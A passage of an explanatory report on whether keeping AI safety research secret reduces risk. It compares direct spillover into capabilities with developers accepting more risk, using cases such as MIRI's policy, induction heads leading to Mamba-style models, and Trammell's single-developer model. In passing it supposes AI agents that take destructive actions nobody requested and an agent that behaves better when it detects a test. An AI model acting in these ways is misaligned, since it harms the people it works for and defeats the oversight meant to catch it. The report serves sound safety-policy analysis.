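# Withholding AI safety research: why it limits direct spillover but not risk-tolerance offsetting

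## Two ways safety research can increase risk

AI safety research is technical work meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of goals nobody intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) describes the aim of this research as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and divides the work into four areas: estimating how likely and how severe harms would be, building systems that behave as specified, monitoring systems in use and intervening when they go wrong, and preparing society for the failures that still occur.

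Safety research probably lowers risk usually, but it can also raise it in two ways. Engineers can reuse a safety technique to make AI systems more capable, which this report calls direct spillover. In risk-tolerance offsetting, the people who run an AI company treat a safety improvement as a reason to build or release something more powerful, or to do so sooner, which uses up some or all of the safety gained. The difference matters when deciding whether safety researchers who fear making things worse should withhold their results.

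### How a developer decides to release a model

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make most of the decisions at issue. These companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. They employ their own safety researchers and also use work from universities, nonprofits and government institutes.

A developer with a finished model can open it to everyone, admit only vetted customers, widen access in stages, or keep it for its own staff. Internal use counts as deployment too. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), outsiders know far less about how companies make that choice than about how they make public releases.

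In the textbook procedure, the developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, where risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. It then estimates the risk of the new system. If the estimate is too high, the developer adds safeguards and estimates again, repeating this until the risk is acceptable or it gives up on the release. Older industries set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require certain safeguards if a model can do some dangerous thing. These thresholds stand in for risk but don't specify how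 much risk the company will accept.

A release from September 2026 illustrates this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two forms. Fable, for general use, has safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic was not fully confident whether the model would significantly help someone with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons, so it assumed that it would. It then applied protections, including real-time automatic filters, controls on who gets exemptions, and security against theft of the model, and judged the remaining catastrophic risk in this category "low, but still not negligible". Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned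 behaviour from "very low" to "low", but still released the model.

Both judgments depend on a risk tolerance, the level of risk a decision-maker will accept in return for the expected benefit. A risk that was "low, but still not negligible" was evidently within Anthropic's tolerance. It may not be within everyone else's, and the estimate itself may be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence that AI risk management works in the real world as limited.

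### One method, two routes

Suppose a small nonprofit finds a better way to supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human oversight. Its researchers train a second model, called the step checker, to read each step of an agent's work and flag the step where it goes wrong. If a company tells an agent to tidy a database and the agent starts deleting records it was told to leave alone, the checker flags the deletion, the agent halts, and a person reviews it. The nonprofit publishes all of its work on the checker.

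A capabilities team at a frontier developer reads the paper. The team wants agents that can manage longer tasks, and its main problem is that an agent learns only whether the whole task succeeded, which makes it hard to tell which of four hundred steps was the mistake. The engineers use the step checker to supply this information, rewarding the agent for steps the checker doesn't flag. Some months later, they have an agent that finishes work its predecessor could not. This is direct spillover, in which safety research improves capabilities without anyone on the team thinking about safety or changing their mind about how much danger is acceptable.

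How common this is depends on the technique. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2018), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend, gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how far rounding errors could have changed the answer. It makes a computation more trustworthy but never faster. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph on its own, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. A safety result like interval arithmetic is fine to publish, but one like probability theory might open a new line of capabilities work years later. MIRI worried that nobody can reliably tell in advance which kind they have.

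Casper and colleagues argue that certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations give a company little competitive edge, so rivals can share them much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. That seems right for a reporting standard. The argument is less reassuring for the step checker, because a small change would turn it into a training method.

(There is a neighbouring worry about misuse. A technique that makes a model follow its operator more exactly also helps an operator with bad intentions, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that papers on alignment should routinely include a short assessment of that danger. The model need not become any more capable for this to happen, so it is a different problem from spillover.)

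The same paper also affects a decision by the company's executives. For eight months they have held back a finished agent, stronger than anything they sell, because in trials it sometimes did destructive things that nobody had asked for. With the step checker running alongside the agent, the safety team's estimate of the risk drops below the company's limit. The executives approve the release because they believe the risk has fallen, though no engineer has used the checker to improve the agent.

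In doing this, they are following the release procedure, which tells a developer to add safeguards until the risk is acceptable and then to go ahead. A good new safeguard can therefore change the decision from not releasing to releasing. Anthropic's first scaling policy, which it substantially revised in February 2026, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Under a rule like that, whoever supplies the protections also ends the pause. Many people in the field would call this a benefit. Casper and colleagues list doubts about reliability and security among the main bottlenecks to the use of AI agents, and describe progress on them as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard".

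### How much of the gain survives

Offsetting comes in degrees. Suppose the step checker cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident by three quarters, whichever agent the company uses. With the current agent, the chance is 2 in 1,000 without the checker. If the company adds the checker and changes nothing else, the chance falls to 0.5 in 1,000.

But the company may replace the current agent with a stronger one. If the stronger agent's risk is 4 in 1,000 without the checker, it is 1 in 1,000 with it. This is partial offsetting, because the company has given up some of the safety gain but people are still safer than before. If a more ambitious agent's risk is 8 in 1,000 without the checker, it is 2 in 1,000 with it. That equals the original risk, so the offsetting is full. If the agent's risk is 12 in 1,000 without the checker, it is 3 in 1,000 with it. The offsetting is then more than full,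 and the world would have been safer if nobody had invented the step checker.

One reason a company that used to accept a risk of 2 in 1,000 would now accept 3 may be that the stronger agent is worth more. A decision-maker who weighs risk against benefit has no reason to stop at the old figure if the new product earns ten times as much, and some developers, such as Meta, do assess benefits alongside risks. Another possible reason is error. If the executives believe that the checker cuts risk to a tenth, they think they are approving 1.2 in 1,000 when they are approving 3. Risk stays the same if the company holds to a fixed limit, estimates risk correctly, and was already at that limit. Otherwise risk can rise or fall, and even a very simple formal model of a single developer can produce all three outcomes.

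The arithmetic leaves out time, and a developer can also respond to a safety gain by releasing sooner. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) describes this effect. Some safety problems are legible, meaning that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand them, and are unlikely to allow a release while they remain unsolved. Other problems are obscure enough that leaders may go ahead without noticing them. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. Dai concludes that, for anyone mainly concerned with existential risk, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. The step checker fits this description quite well. It catches the visible blunders that were holding executives back from a release, but it may do nothing about an agent that recognises when it is being tested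 and behaves better during the test.

Several people who commented on Dai's post doubted that leaders wait at all. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the developer xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot, Grok. Another expected competitive pressure to push leaders into deploying a system even after someone had shown them a 20 percent chance of catastrophic unsolved problems. If they are right, there is little offsetting, because a company that already builds and releases everything it can has no caution left to relax. For such a company, the step checker is a straightforward gain. But there seems to be at least some restraint. Anthropic, for example, kept Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters strict enough to block certain harmless requests while it worked on making them more robust. It is much harder to say how much restraint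 there is across the industry.

Even full offsetting is not necessarily bad. A railway that fits better brakes may run faster trains, and if the remaining danger is one that passengers and neighbours should accept, the brakes still bring a benefit in the form of shorter journeys. Offsetting does harm only if the developer tolerates more risk than other people should accept. There are reasons to expect this of AI companies. They receive the revenue, while much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. Their leaders may also underestimate the danger and so tolerate more risk than they intend to.

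### What secrecy can reach

Spillover can happen only if the technical details reach people who build capabilities, and it doesn't depend on what anyone believes about safety. Offsetting, however, requires a decision-maker to believe that risk has fallen, and the technical details hardly matter. The executives who approved the stronger agent could not have built the step checker. A briefing from their safety team was enough to convince them, and would have been enough even if it had been wrong.

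Either effect can occur without the other. If the nonprofit keeps its design secret and supplies the checker as a sealed product that halts an agent when necessary and reveals nothing else, the capabilities team gets very little to work with, but the executives are as reassured as before. If the nonprofit instead publishes in full but the company's safety team does not trust the result, the engineers use it to train a better agent, while the executives still do not release the agent they had shelved.

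Withholding safety research, as MIRI decided in 2018 to do by default with most of its results, can limit direct spillover because it keeps the details from outsiders who would reuse them. It does not limit risk-tolerance offsetting, because a developer that uses the unpublished research still knows that its systems are safer. Addressing offsetting therefore requires limits on what developers build and release.

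If the nonprofit withholds the step checker from developers as well as from the public, it prevents offsetting, because no executive hears of the checker and the stronger agent stays unreleased. But the agent already on sale then keeps running at 2 in 1,000 when it could be running at 0.5 in 1,000. MIRI accepted that for its own research to be useful in the long run, the findings would have to be released where they could affect how people build AI. Withholding results from developers can delay that, and the delay may help if people use it to solve other problems or to set limits. Once the developer gets the results, it learns that its systems can be safer and has the same decision to make about releasing the stronger agent.

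## The record of keeping safety research secret

### MIRI's 2018 policy

In November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". These results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI would withhold them even from other safety researchers, though it kept the option of sharing a finding later with a chosen group, such as another closed safety team.

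MIRI described the aim of its research as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity in ways that a student today is not. MIRI thought that people, including its own staff, were still confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal. Its new projects looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that trains today's neural networks, because MIRI wanted a foundation that people could understand from the start.

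It gave five reasons for keeping this work to itself:

1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk.
2. Half-formed ideas are not much use to outsiders. Michael Faraday recorded his electrical discoveries in hundreds of pages of notes, and most scientists could safely skip them and wait for James Clerk Maxwell's equations.
3. Researchers reach the important insights sooner if they don't have to write for a wide audience or justify their intuitions to it.
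4. Insights about alignment might lead to insights about capabilities, and the researchers had found that they thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this.
5. Even when such a worry turned out to be silly, it was better to examine it before publishing an idea than before mentioning it to a colleague.

The first three reasons would apply equally to a group whose results could not be used to build AI. Only the last two concern direct spillover, and even they are partly about the researchers' state of mind. MIRI had noticed its staff shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. Staff reported that their brainstorming went further in "closed" retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out. These were the researchers' own impressions, and MIRI did not compare what they produced in open and closed settings.

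MIRI did not think all of its results were dangerous. It wanted to spread harmless ones, for which its example was interval arithmetic, as widely as possible so that capabilities researchers would adopt them. Because other results might turn out to be more like probability theory, it favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time. It also pointed out that spillover is less of a worry if advanced AI is close, because a basic insight would then have little time to lead to new capabilities.

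MIRI expected its secrecy policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to recruit and evaluate researchers, since there would be fewer chances to try out a collaboration. Researchers elsewhere would lose the benefit of its insights, and MIRI would lose their feedback. Donors would have less information to base their decisions on. Secrecy would also be a social and logistical burden. MIRI planned to work on the recruitment problem and was not very worried about slowing down outsiders, but it expected to face the other drawbacks more or less in full. It still predicted that the policy would speed up its research significantly overall.

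Some outsiders were more bothered by the secrecy than MIRI was. In the discussion under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), someone planning a dissertation on related problems said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had. Another commenter worried that future recruits, who learn the field by reading what its researchers publish, might arrive five years later knowing less. A third compared the situation to biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain attacks in case they give attackers ideas. That commenter supported the caution but thought that keeping what you think about separate from what you discuss had a real downside.

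In its explanation of the policy, MIRI always described the danger as somebody learning an idea and using it to build something more capable. It did not discuss the possibility that developers would accept more risk once they had safer methods. MIRI probably left this out because it thought alignment was so far from solved that its results were unlikely to make developers overconfident, even though it expected those results to reach them eventually.

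### What became of the research

In 2018, MIRI kept more of its work non-public than Scott Garrabrant, who led one of its research programmes, had expected when he made his predictions for the year. In MIRI's review of 2018, Garrabrant rated the published results below his predictions in three of five areas and level with them in the other two. MIRI warned that the published work was not a good guide to its overall progress, which may well have been true, but nobody outside MIRI could check.

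Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to new experiments. Most of MIRI's other research at the time was also nondisclosed by default.

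MIRI abandoned the research partly because it was moving too slowly, even though MIRI had expected secrecy to speed it up. This doesn't show that secrecy slowed the research, because the problem was very hard and an open version of the programme might have failed too. But if the theory did have a flaw, outside critics might have found it earlier, and MIRI had lost much of their feedback by keeping the work secret.

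A MIRI employee, giving a personal view in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called a large research push in 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" but said it produced essentially nothing. MIRI's experience is very weak evidence about whether secrecy can prevent direct spillover, because there is no public sign that the withheld research contained anything a capabilities team would have wanted.

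The predicted funding problem is also hard to see in MIRI's figures. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018. By December 2020 it had received about $6.4 million for that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. A few large donors may be willing to support work that the public cannot see. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* thought that withholding work might be reasonable when the money comes from large private donors, but was a poor way to raise money from everyone else.

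MIRI held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. Its 2025 fundraiser raised about $3.4 million including matching funds, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), compared with $951,000 in its 2018 annual fundraiser. By 2025 MIRI was doing much more of its work in public, which may have helped, but public concern about AI had also grown a great deal.

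By this time, MIRI had turned from alignment research to communications and policy. It had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research in 2021 and 2022 (*MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*), which left the secrecy policy with much less to cover. In its plans for 2026, MIRI (2025) described its governance work as finding out how to halt the development of superintelligence and talking to policymakers about it. MIRI once relied on controlling its own results, but it now wants limits on what developers build. It changed because it had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time and had found the public and politicians more willing to listen than it expected, not because of risk-tolerance offsetting.

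### How induction heads ended up in new architectures

Capabilities researchers have reused some published safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example, but the reuse of induction heads is easier to trace because the people who reused the idea said where they got it.

Induction heads are a discovery of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations happen inside a neural network. Many safety researchers hope it will eventually let people inspect a model for dangerous behaviour before that behaviour appears. In 2022, Olsson and other researchers at Anthropic published a study of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer contains many attention heads, small components that copy relevant information forward from earlier text.

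*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains induction heads with the sequence A B C A B, where the model has to predict what follows the second B. A head in an early layer first labels each token, or piece of text, with the token just before it. The induction head, in a later layer, then searches for a token labeled "preceded by B", finds C, and raises the odds of C coming next. Induction heads appear suddenly during training, just as the model gets much better at in-context learning, or picking up a pattern from the text in front of it. Researchers who disabled heads in a small model confirmed that induction heads contribute to this ability.

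People outside interpretability were interested because attention is expensive. It compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models are a cheaper design. They keep a memory of fixed size and update it with each new token by a rule of the form

x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i

where x is the memory, u is the incoming token, and A and B are numbers that the model learns in training. The cost grows nearly in proportion to the length of the text. Until late 2022, though, these models were noticeably worse than transformers at language.

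Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason using two small tests related to the induction-heads research. In one, a model reads 30 tokens and has to recall which token came after a special marker. A small attention model scored 100 percent. Two existing state space models scored 35.6 and 6.8 percent, while guessing would score 5 percent. Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs were bad at remembering a token that follows a particular event and at comparing tokens across a sequence. They built a new layer, H3, to do both. One part of H3 stores recent tokens, another keeps a chosen token for the rest of the text, and multiplication steps between them compare tokens. H3 scored 100 percent on the recall test.

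H3 also did better than the two older designs on real text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a collection of web pages, a transformer scored 20.6, H3 scored 21.0, and the two older designs scored 24.9 and 24.0. When Fu and colleagues kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest, the mixed model scored 19.6, better than the transformer.

A year later, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) made B and some of the other parameters depend on the current token. In earlier state space models, A and B are the same for every token, so the model cannot retain one word and discard the next based on their content. Gu and Dao wrote that this selection mechanism built on intuitions from two test tasks, one of which was induction heads. They also combined H3's design with a standard part of the transformer. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers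 twice its size, and Mamba generated text about five times as fast as a comparable transformer.

Large models now use this design. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) presents a family of models built mostly from mixture-of-experts layers, which activate only part of the network for each token, and layers of Mamba-2, Mamba's successor. The models have only a few attention layers. The largest, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters. It matches the accuracy of other leading open models at five times their speed, and anyone can download it.

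It is hard to say how much of this NVIDIA owes to the research on induction heads. Fu and colleagues also drew on an older recall test and an approximation of attention that takes less compute. When they added two attention layers to one of the older state space models, it scored 19.8, almost as good as the mixed H3 model's 19.6 (lower is better). Attention can already do the kind of recall that H3 was built for, so the H3 layer, which helped a lot on its own, added very little once a model had attention layers. Nemotron 3 also keeps some attention layers, and part of its speed comes from other features. The induction-heads paper probably gave engineers a useful test and a clearer idea of what was missing, but they might have noticed the gap without it.

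### Whether publishing it was a mistake

People who work on AI safety have argued about this case. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, says this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art, but treats the example as a reason to worry more about publishing interpretability research. A commenter on the post was less worried because, as far as they knew, no capability advance credited to interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Nemotron 3 has since weakened that argument, at least for open models.

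Another commenter considered the whole field of interpretability harmful on balance. The commenter argued that any general insight into how networks function will mostly help capabilities, because improving capabilities is easier than alignment and more people work on it. The commenter proposed studying narrower questions, such as what a model values and how to change it, because the answers are less useful for making models stronger.

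A reply pointed out a gap in this reasoning. If capabilities are easier because there are many ways to improve them, one more adds little, whereas one more way to make progress on alignment could matter enormously if there are hardly any. An insight that helps both might then be worth publishing even if capabilities teams use it far more often. This seems right, but only if the insight actually helps with alignment, and several people in the discussion agreed that interpretability had not yet done much there. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field hosted by Stanford, by contrast lists better state space models among interpretability's successes.

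One experienced researcher in the discussion thought that barriers to publishing would damage a young field, and that newcomers worried far too much about the effects of publishing, since a first paper is very unlikely to affect anything. That is probably good advice for most newcomers, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to publish a paper like the one on induction heads, because hardly anyone could have foreseen which architecture it would influence.

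### Secrecy at Conjecture and Google DeepMind

Conjecture, an AI safety company, took a more procedural approach than MIRI. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) classed every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, and only specified groups could know about a private one. Staff were to share secrets by word of mouth where possible, and anyone who leaked deliberately would be dismissed, including senior leaders. A private project could become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed.

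Conjecture's policy covered only information that could speed up the development of advanced AI. This included code or theory for training networks faster. Conjecture also wanted to hide its use of, or even interest in, published training techniques, because its interest might draw attention to them. This is a sharper view of how ideas spread than the one in MIRI's post. A team choosing among a hundred published techniques learns something valuable if it finds out which one a competent rival has picked. But Conjecture, like MIRI, was thinking about people who might build stronger systems. Its rules did not address a developer that becomes less cautious after hearing of a safety improvement.

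Large developers have a different motive for secrecy. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) noted that the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The company wanted to stop competitors from benefiting from its research. The new rules also made it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in its products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

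This kind of secrecy withholds a technique from rivals while the company that invented it keeps using it. If the technique improves both safety and capabilities, the embargo may slow direct spillover to other companies, but it does not slow reuse by DeepMind's own engineers. MIRI did not have this problem because it was not training frontier models, so its secrecy had a different effect from a developer's, even if the rules look similar.

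### Rediscovery, leaks and people who change jobs

Keeping a result secret is useful only until others find it. MIRI acknowledged in 2018 that the longer it waited to release a result, the more likely someone else was to discover it independently.

Two groups doing interpretability work found, at about the same time, that they could steer a language model by adding a chosen pattern of numbers to its internal activity while it was running. One group called its method activation additions and the other called it inference-time intervention. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* described them as independent paths to a similar technique. Withholding either result would have gained very little time, because the other group had also found the technique.

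The risk of rediscovery surely varies by idea. Thousands of people study transformers and can run the same experiments on the same public models, so somebody else might have found induction heads quite soon. MIRI could probably have kept an insight into replacing gradient descent to itself for years, because few people were looking for one with its methods. Unfortunately, the ideas that are easiest to keep secret may also be those that capabilities teams would be slowest to use. Fu and colleagues published H3 in the same year as the induction-heads paper that influenced it. They could move quickly because the finding concerned the kind of model everyone was already building, which is also why it would have been hard to hide for long.

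Leaks are a problem even when nobody else is close. Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 employees has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is about 21 percent (0.95^30). At 99 percent each, it is 74 percent, and at 90 percent each, it is 4 percent. Conjecture did not measure these probabilities, and the calculation assumes that employees keep secrets independently of one another. The arithmetic still shows why the company wanted only a short list of people to know each secret. With five people at 95 percent each, the chance of keeping it is 77 percent, but very few colleagues can then spot a mistake. Conjecture designed these rules mainly to prevent accidents and left protection against spies for later policies.

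People also take what they know to their next employer. Zeki Data, a company that tracks the movement of technical staff, found that 60 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to three direct competitors: 25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Nolan reports that DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026.

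The figures don't show which ideas these people took with them, and confidentiality agreements may have stopped some of them from sharing what they knew. But an engineer who spent a year learning that a method works will still know that after changing jobs, and knowing which approaches failed can save a new employer months. A six-month embargo on a paper has limited value if one of its authors joins a rival in the third month.

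Secrecy may even cause more people to leave. Zeki's researchers think that DeepMind's stricter publication rules weakened one of its main attractions for scientists. Staff whom Nolan interviewed also gave reasons such as better pay elsewhere, low morale and the chance to own shares in a company about to go public, so the publication rules may have played only a small part. But a developer that withholds research from its rivals also has to keep its researchers, some of whom joined because they wanted to publish.

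## A model of one developer, and what secrecy changes in it

Leaks and job changes limit how much secrecy can reduce direct spillover. But even a policy that never leaked would leave risk-tolerance offsetting in place. The economist Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) models one developer with no rivals, and its simple algebra shows why offsetting would remain, as well as a few cases where the argument fails. Trammell used AI as the running example but did not know whether the effect is large or small there.

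### How much capability the developer chooses

People outside the developer first do some amount of safety work, S. The developer sees the result and chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The system then either causes an existential catastrophe straight away or turns out to be safe. The chance of survival is

P = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. If C is zero, survival is certain. P falls as C rises, and for any C above zero it rises with S. Doubling both leaves P where it was.

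The developer gets nothing if there is a catastrophe and C + k if people survive, where k is how much it prefers life without the system to a catastrophe. Trammell measures C by its benefit to the developer, so going from 1 to 2 doubles the benefit, however much the model's size changes. C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe, which was Trammell's reply to the objection that some useful AI is plainly harmless.

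The developer wants to make its expected payoff, P(C + k), as large as possible. If it raises C slightly, the payoff from survival grows in proportion to 1/(C + k), while the chance of survival shrinks in proportion to 1/S. It is worth continuing as long as the gain is larger than the loss, which means as long as C + k is less than S. The developer therefore stops at

C = S − k

or at zero if S is no larger than k. Putting this choice into the formula for survival gives

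P = e^(−(1 − k/S)).

The result depends heavily on the order of events. If the developer fixed C first and outsiders did their safety work afterwards, all of that work would go into raising P. Trammell thinks reality is somewhere in between, because companies respond to new safety work after a delay. The model also leaves out the developer's own safety team. A company might do less safety work itself when outsiders help, which economists call crowding out. Trammell set this aside to look at the choice of C alone.

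### Why more safety work can lower the chance of survival

If k is zero, the developer considers life without the system no better than the catastrophe. P is then e^(−1), or about 0.37, whatever S is. If outsiders double S, the developer doubles C, and the danger to everyone stays the same.

Most people would put k above zero, which makes the offsetting more than full. If k is 1, the developer builds nothing risky while S is 1 or less, and P is 1. At S = 2 it chooses C = 1, and P is 0.61. At S = 4 it chooses C = 3, and P is 0.47. At S = 10 it chooses C = 9, and P is 0.41. P falls because, once S is above 1, the developer chooses C so that C + k equals S. When S doubles, C + k doubles too, and since k doesn't change, C more than doubles.

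In this version of the model, safety work raises P only if k is negative, meaning the developer thinks life without its system is worse than the catastrophe.

Trammell explains the result with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If a government pays for better carrot farming, carrots get cheaper and the shopper will probably buy more of them, but may buy more or fewer potatoes. The developer similarly wants both capability and survival, and has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Safety work reduces how much survival the developer gives up for each unit of capability, so it acts as a subsidy for capability, even though people fund it because they want survival.

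Something similar happened in aviation. Safety improvements made flying worthwhile, so they also made most plane crashes possible. If planes still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total.

A developer can have a positive k and still accept enormous risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it if it cures ageing and doesn't kill them. Launching immediately then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40 years. In Trammell's terms, k is positive but tiny next to C. Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, and people who count them may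 find such a gamble much less attractive.

### The technical ceiling

In the model so far, the developer can always build something more valuable. In practice it has a technical ceiling, M, set by the most capable system it could build now if safety were no concern. When S is above k, the developer therefore chooses the smaller of M and S − k.

With k = 1 and M = 2, P falls from 0.61 at S = 2 to 0.51 at S = 3, where the developer reaches its ceiling. Beyond that point it has nothing more capable to build, so further safety work raises P to 0.61 at S = 4, 0.78 at S = 8 and 0.90 at S = 20. Trammell expects this U shape to be typical. For example, once airlines were getting most of the possible benefit from flying, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight, because flying more recklessly would have benefited passengers very little.

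The sharp turn at S = 3 is an artefact of the simple formula. Trammell points out that a developer near its ceiling would probably still hold back slightly, so it could still offset a little of each improvement.

Trammell concludes that safety work should typically do more harm than good if people prefer life without the system to the catastrophe and the developer is getting far less benefit than it would if safety were no concern. Heroin seems to meet both conditions. It kills fewer people than alcohol, mainly because its danger deters most people from using it. Trammell thinks that if heroin became as safe as alcohol, more people might eventually use it than now drink, and it could then cause more deaths than alcohol does.

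Still, Trammell thinks offsetting is usually only partial. The developer, or whoever is taking the risk, is often already fairly close to the ceiling. People also take time to respond, so everyone is safer for a while after each improvement. This delay also makes offsetting hard to notice. A researcher who sees no change in the month after publishing a safety paper has learned very little about its effect over five years.

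In 2024 Trammell believed that safety concerns were barely holding AI developers back, but expected this to change as systems became more valuable and more dangerous. A commenter on the post doubted it ever would. By 2026 there was at least one clear case of restraint. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release of models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would need safeguards nobody had yet developed, though Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported a public version a week later. Anthropic had already built the model, so for a while the constraint on its release was risk.

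Trammell's example of possible offsetting is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. This training makes models more reliable, so it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. Trammell keeps offsetting separate from direct spillover, which can be added to the model of one developer by letting reuse of a safety method raise M.

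### The step checker under different kinds of disclosure

We can now apply the model to the step checker from the first section. The numbers are this report's own illustration, not estimates of real risks, and the danger is set very high to make the differences easy to see.

Suppose k = 1 and M = 2, and the checker would raise S from 2 to 4. Before anyone invents it, the developer chooses C = 1 and P is 0.61. If the developer used the checker and kept C at 1, P would rise to 0.78.

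But with S at 4, the developer would like to raise C from 1 to 3. Its ceiling lets it go only to 2. P is then e^(−2/4), or 0.61, so the safety gain is gone. If its engineers also reuse the checker to train better agents, and this raises the ceiling to 3, the developer increases C to 3 and P falls to 0.47.

Secrecy can prevent only the fall from 0.61 to 0.47. If the nonprofit supplied the checker as a sealed product, M would stay at 2, but the developer would still move from C = 1 to C = 2.

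| What happens to the step checker | Actual S | S the executives believe | Ceiling M | C chosen | P |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The nonprofit withholds it from everyone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| The developer uses it for safety only | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.61 |
| The developer uses it for safety and reuses it for capabilities | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.47 |
| Engineers reuse it for capabilities only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.61 |
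| The safety team uses it without the executives knowing | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.78 |
| The developer announces it but doesn't use it | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.37 |
| The developer uses it under a cap of C = 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.78 |

In this example, reusing safety research for capabilities does no harm by itself. The developer can build a stronger system, but it was already holding back because of risk, and nothing has made it less worried. Spillover becomes dangerous only once the safety gain has removed that reason for restraint. Secrecy is therefore most useful when technique limits the developer, while a cap is most useful when concern about risk limits it.

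The cap counters both effects. P stays at 0.78 even if the engineers raise the ceiling to 3, because they are not allowed to deploy what they can now build. Trammell also suggests this remedy, a policy that raises S and limits C. But the cap has to be low enough. A cap of 1.5 would give a P of 0.69, and a cap of 2 would change nothing unless spillover raised the ceiling. The model assumes that the developer obeys the cap.

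P is 0.61 whether the checker is withheld from everyone or the developer uses it in secret from its rivals and the public. But people get more from the system if the developer uses the checker, because C is 2 instead of 1. Someone who cares only about survival therefore has no reason to prefer either option, while someone who also wants the benefits would prefer secret use.

The cap also lowers the developer's expected payoff, from about 1.82 when it uses the checker and chooses C = 2 to 1.56. A person who gains as much from C as the developer does, but values life without the system at more than about 2.5 instead of 1, would prefer the cap. A person who gets none of the benefits but would suffer in the catastrophe would prefer it at any positive k.

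### Which results depend on the numbers

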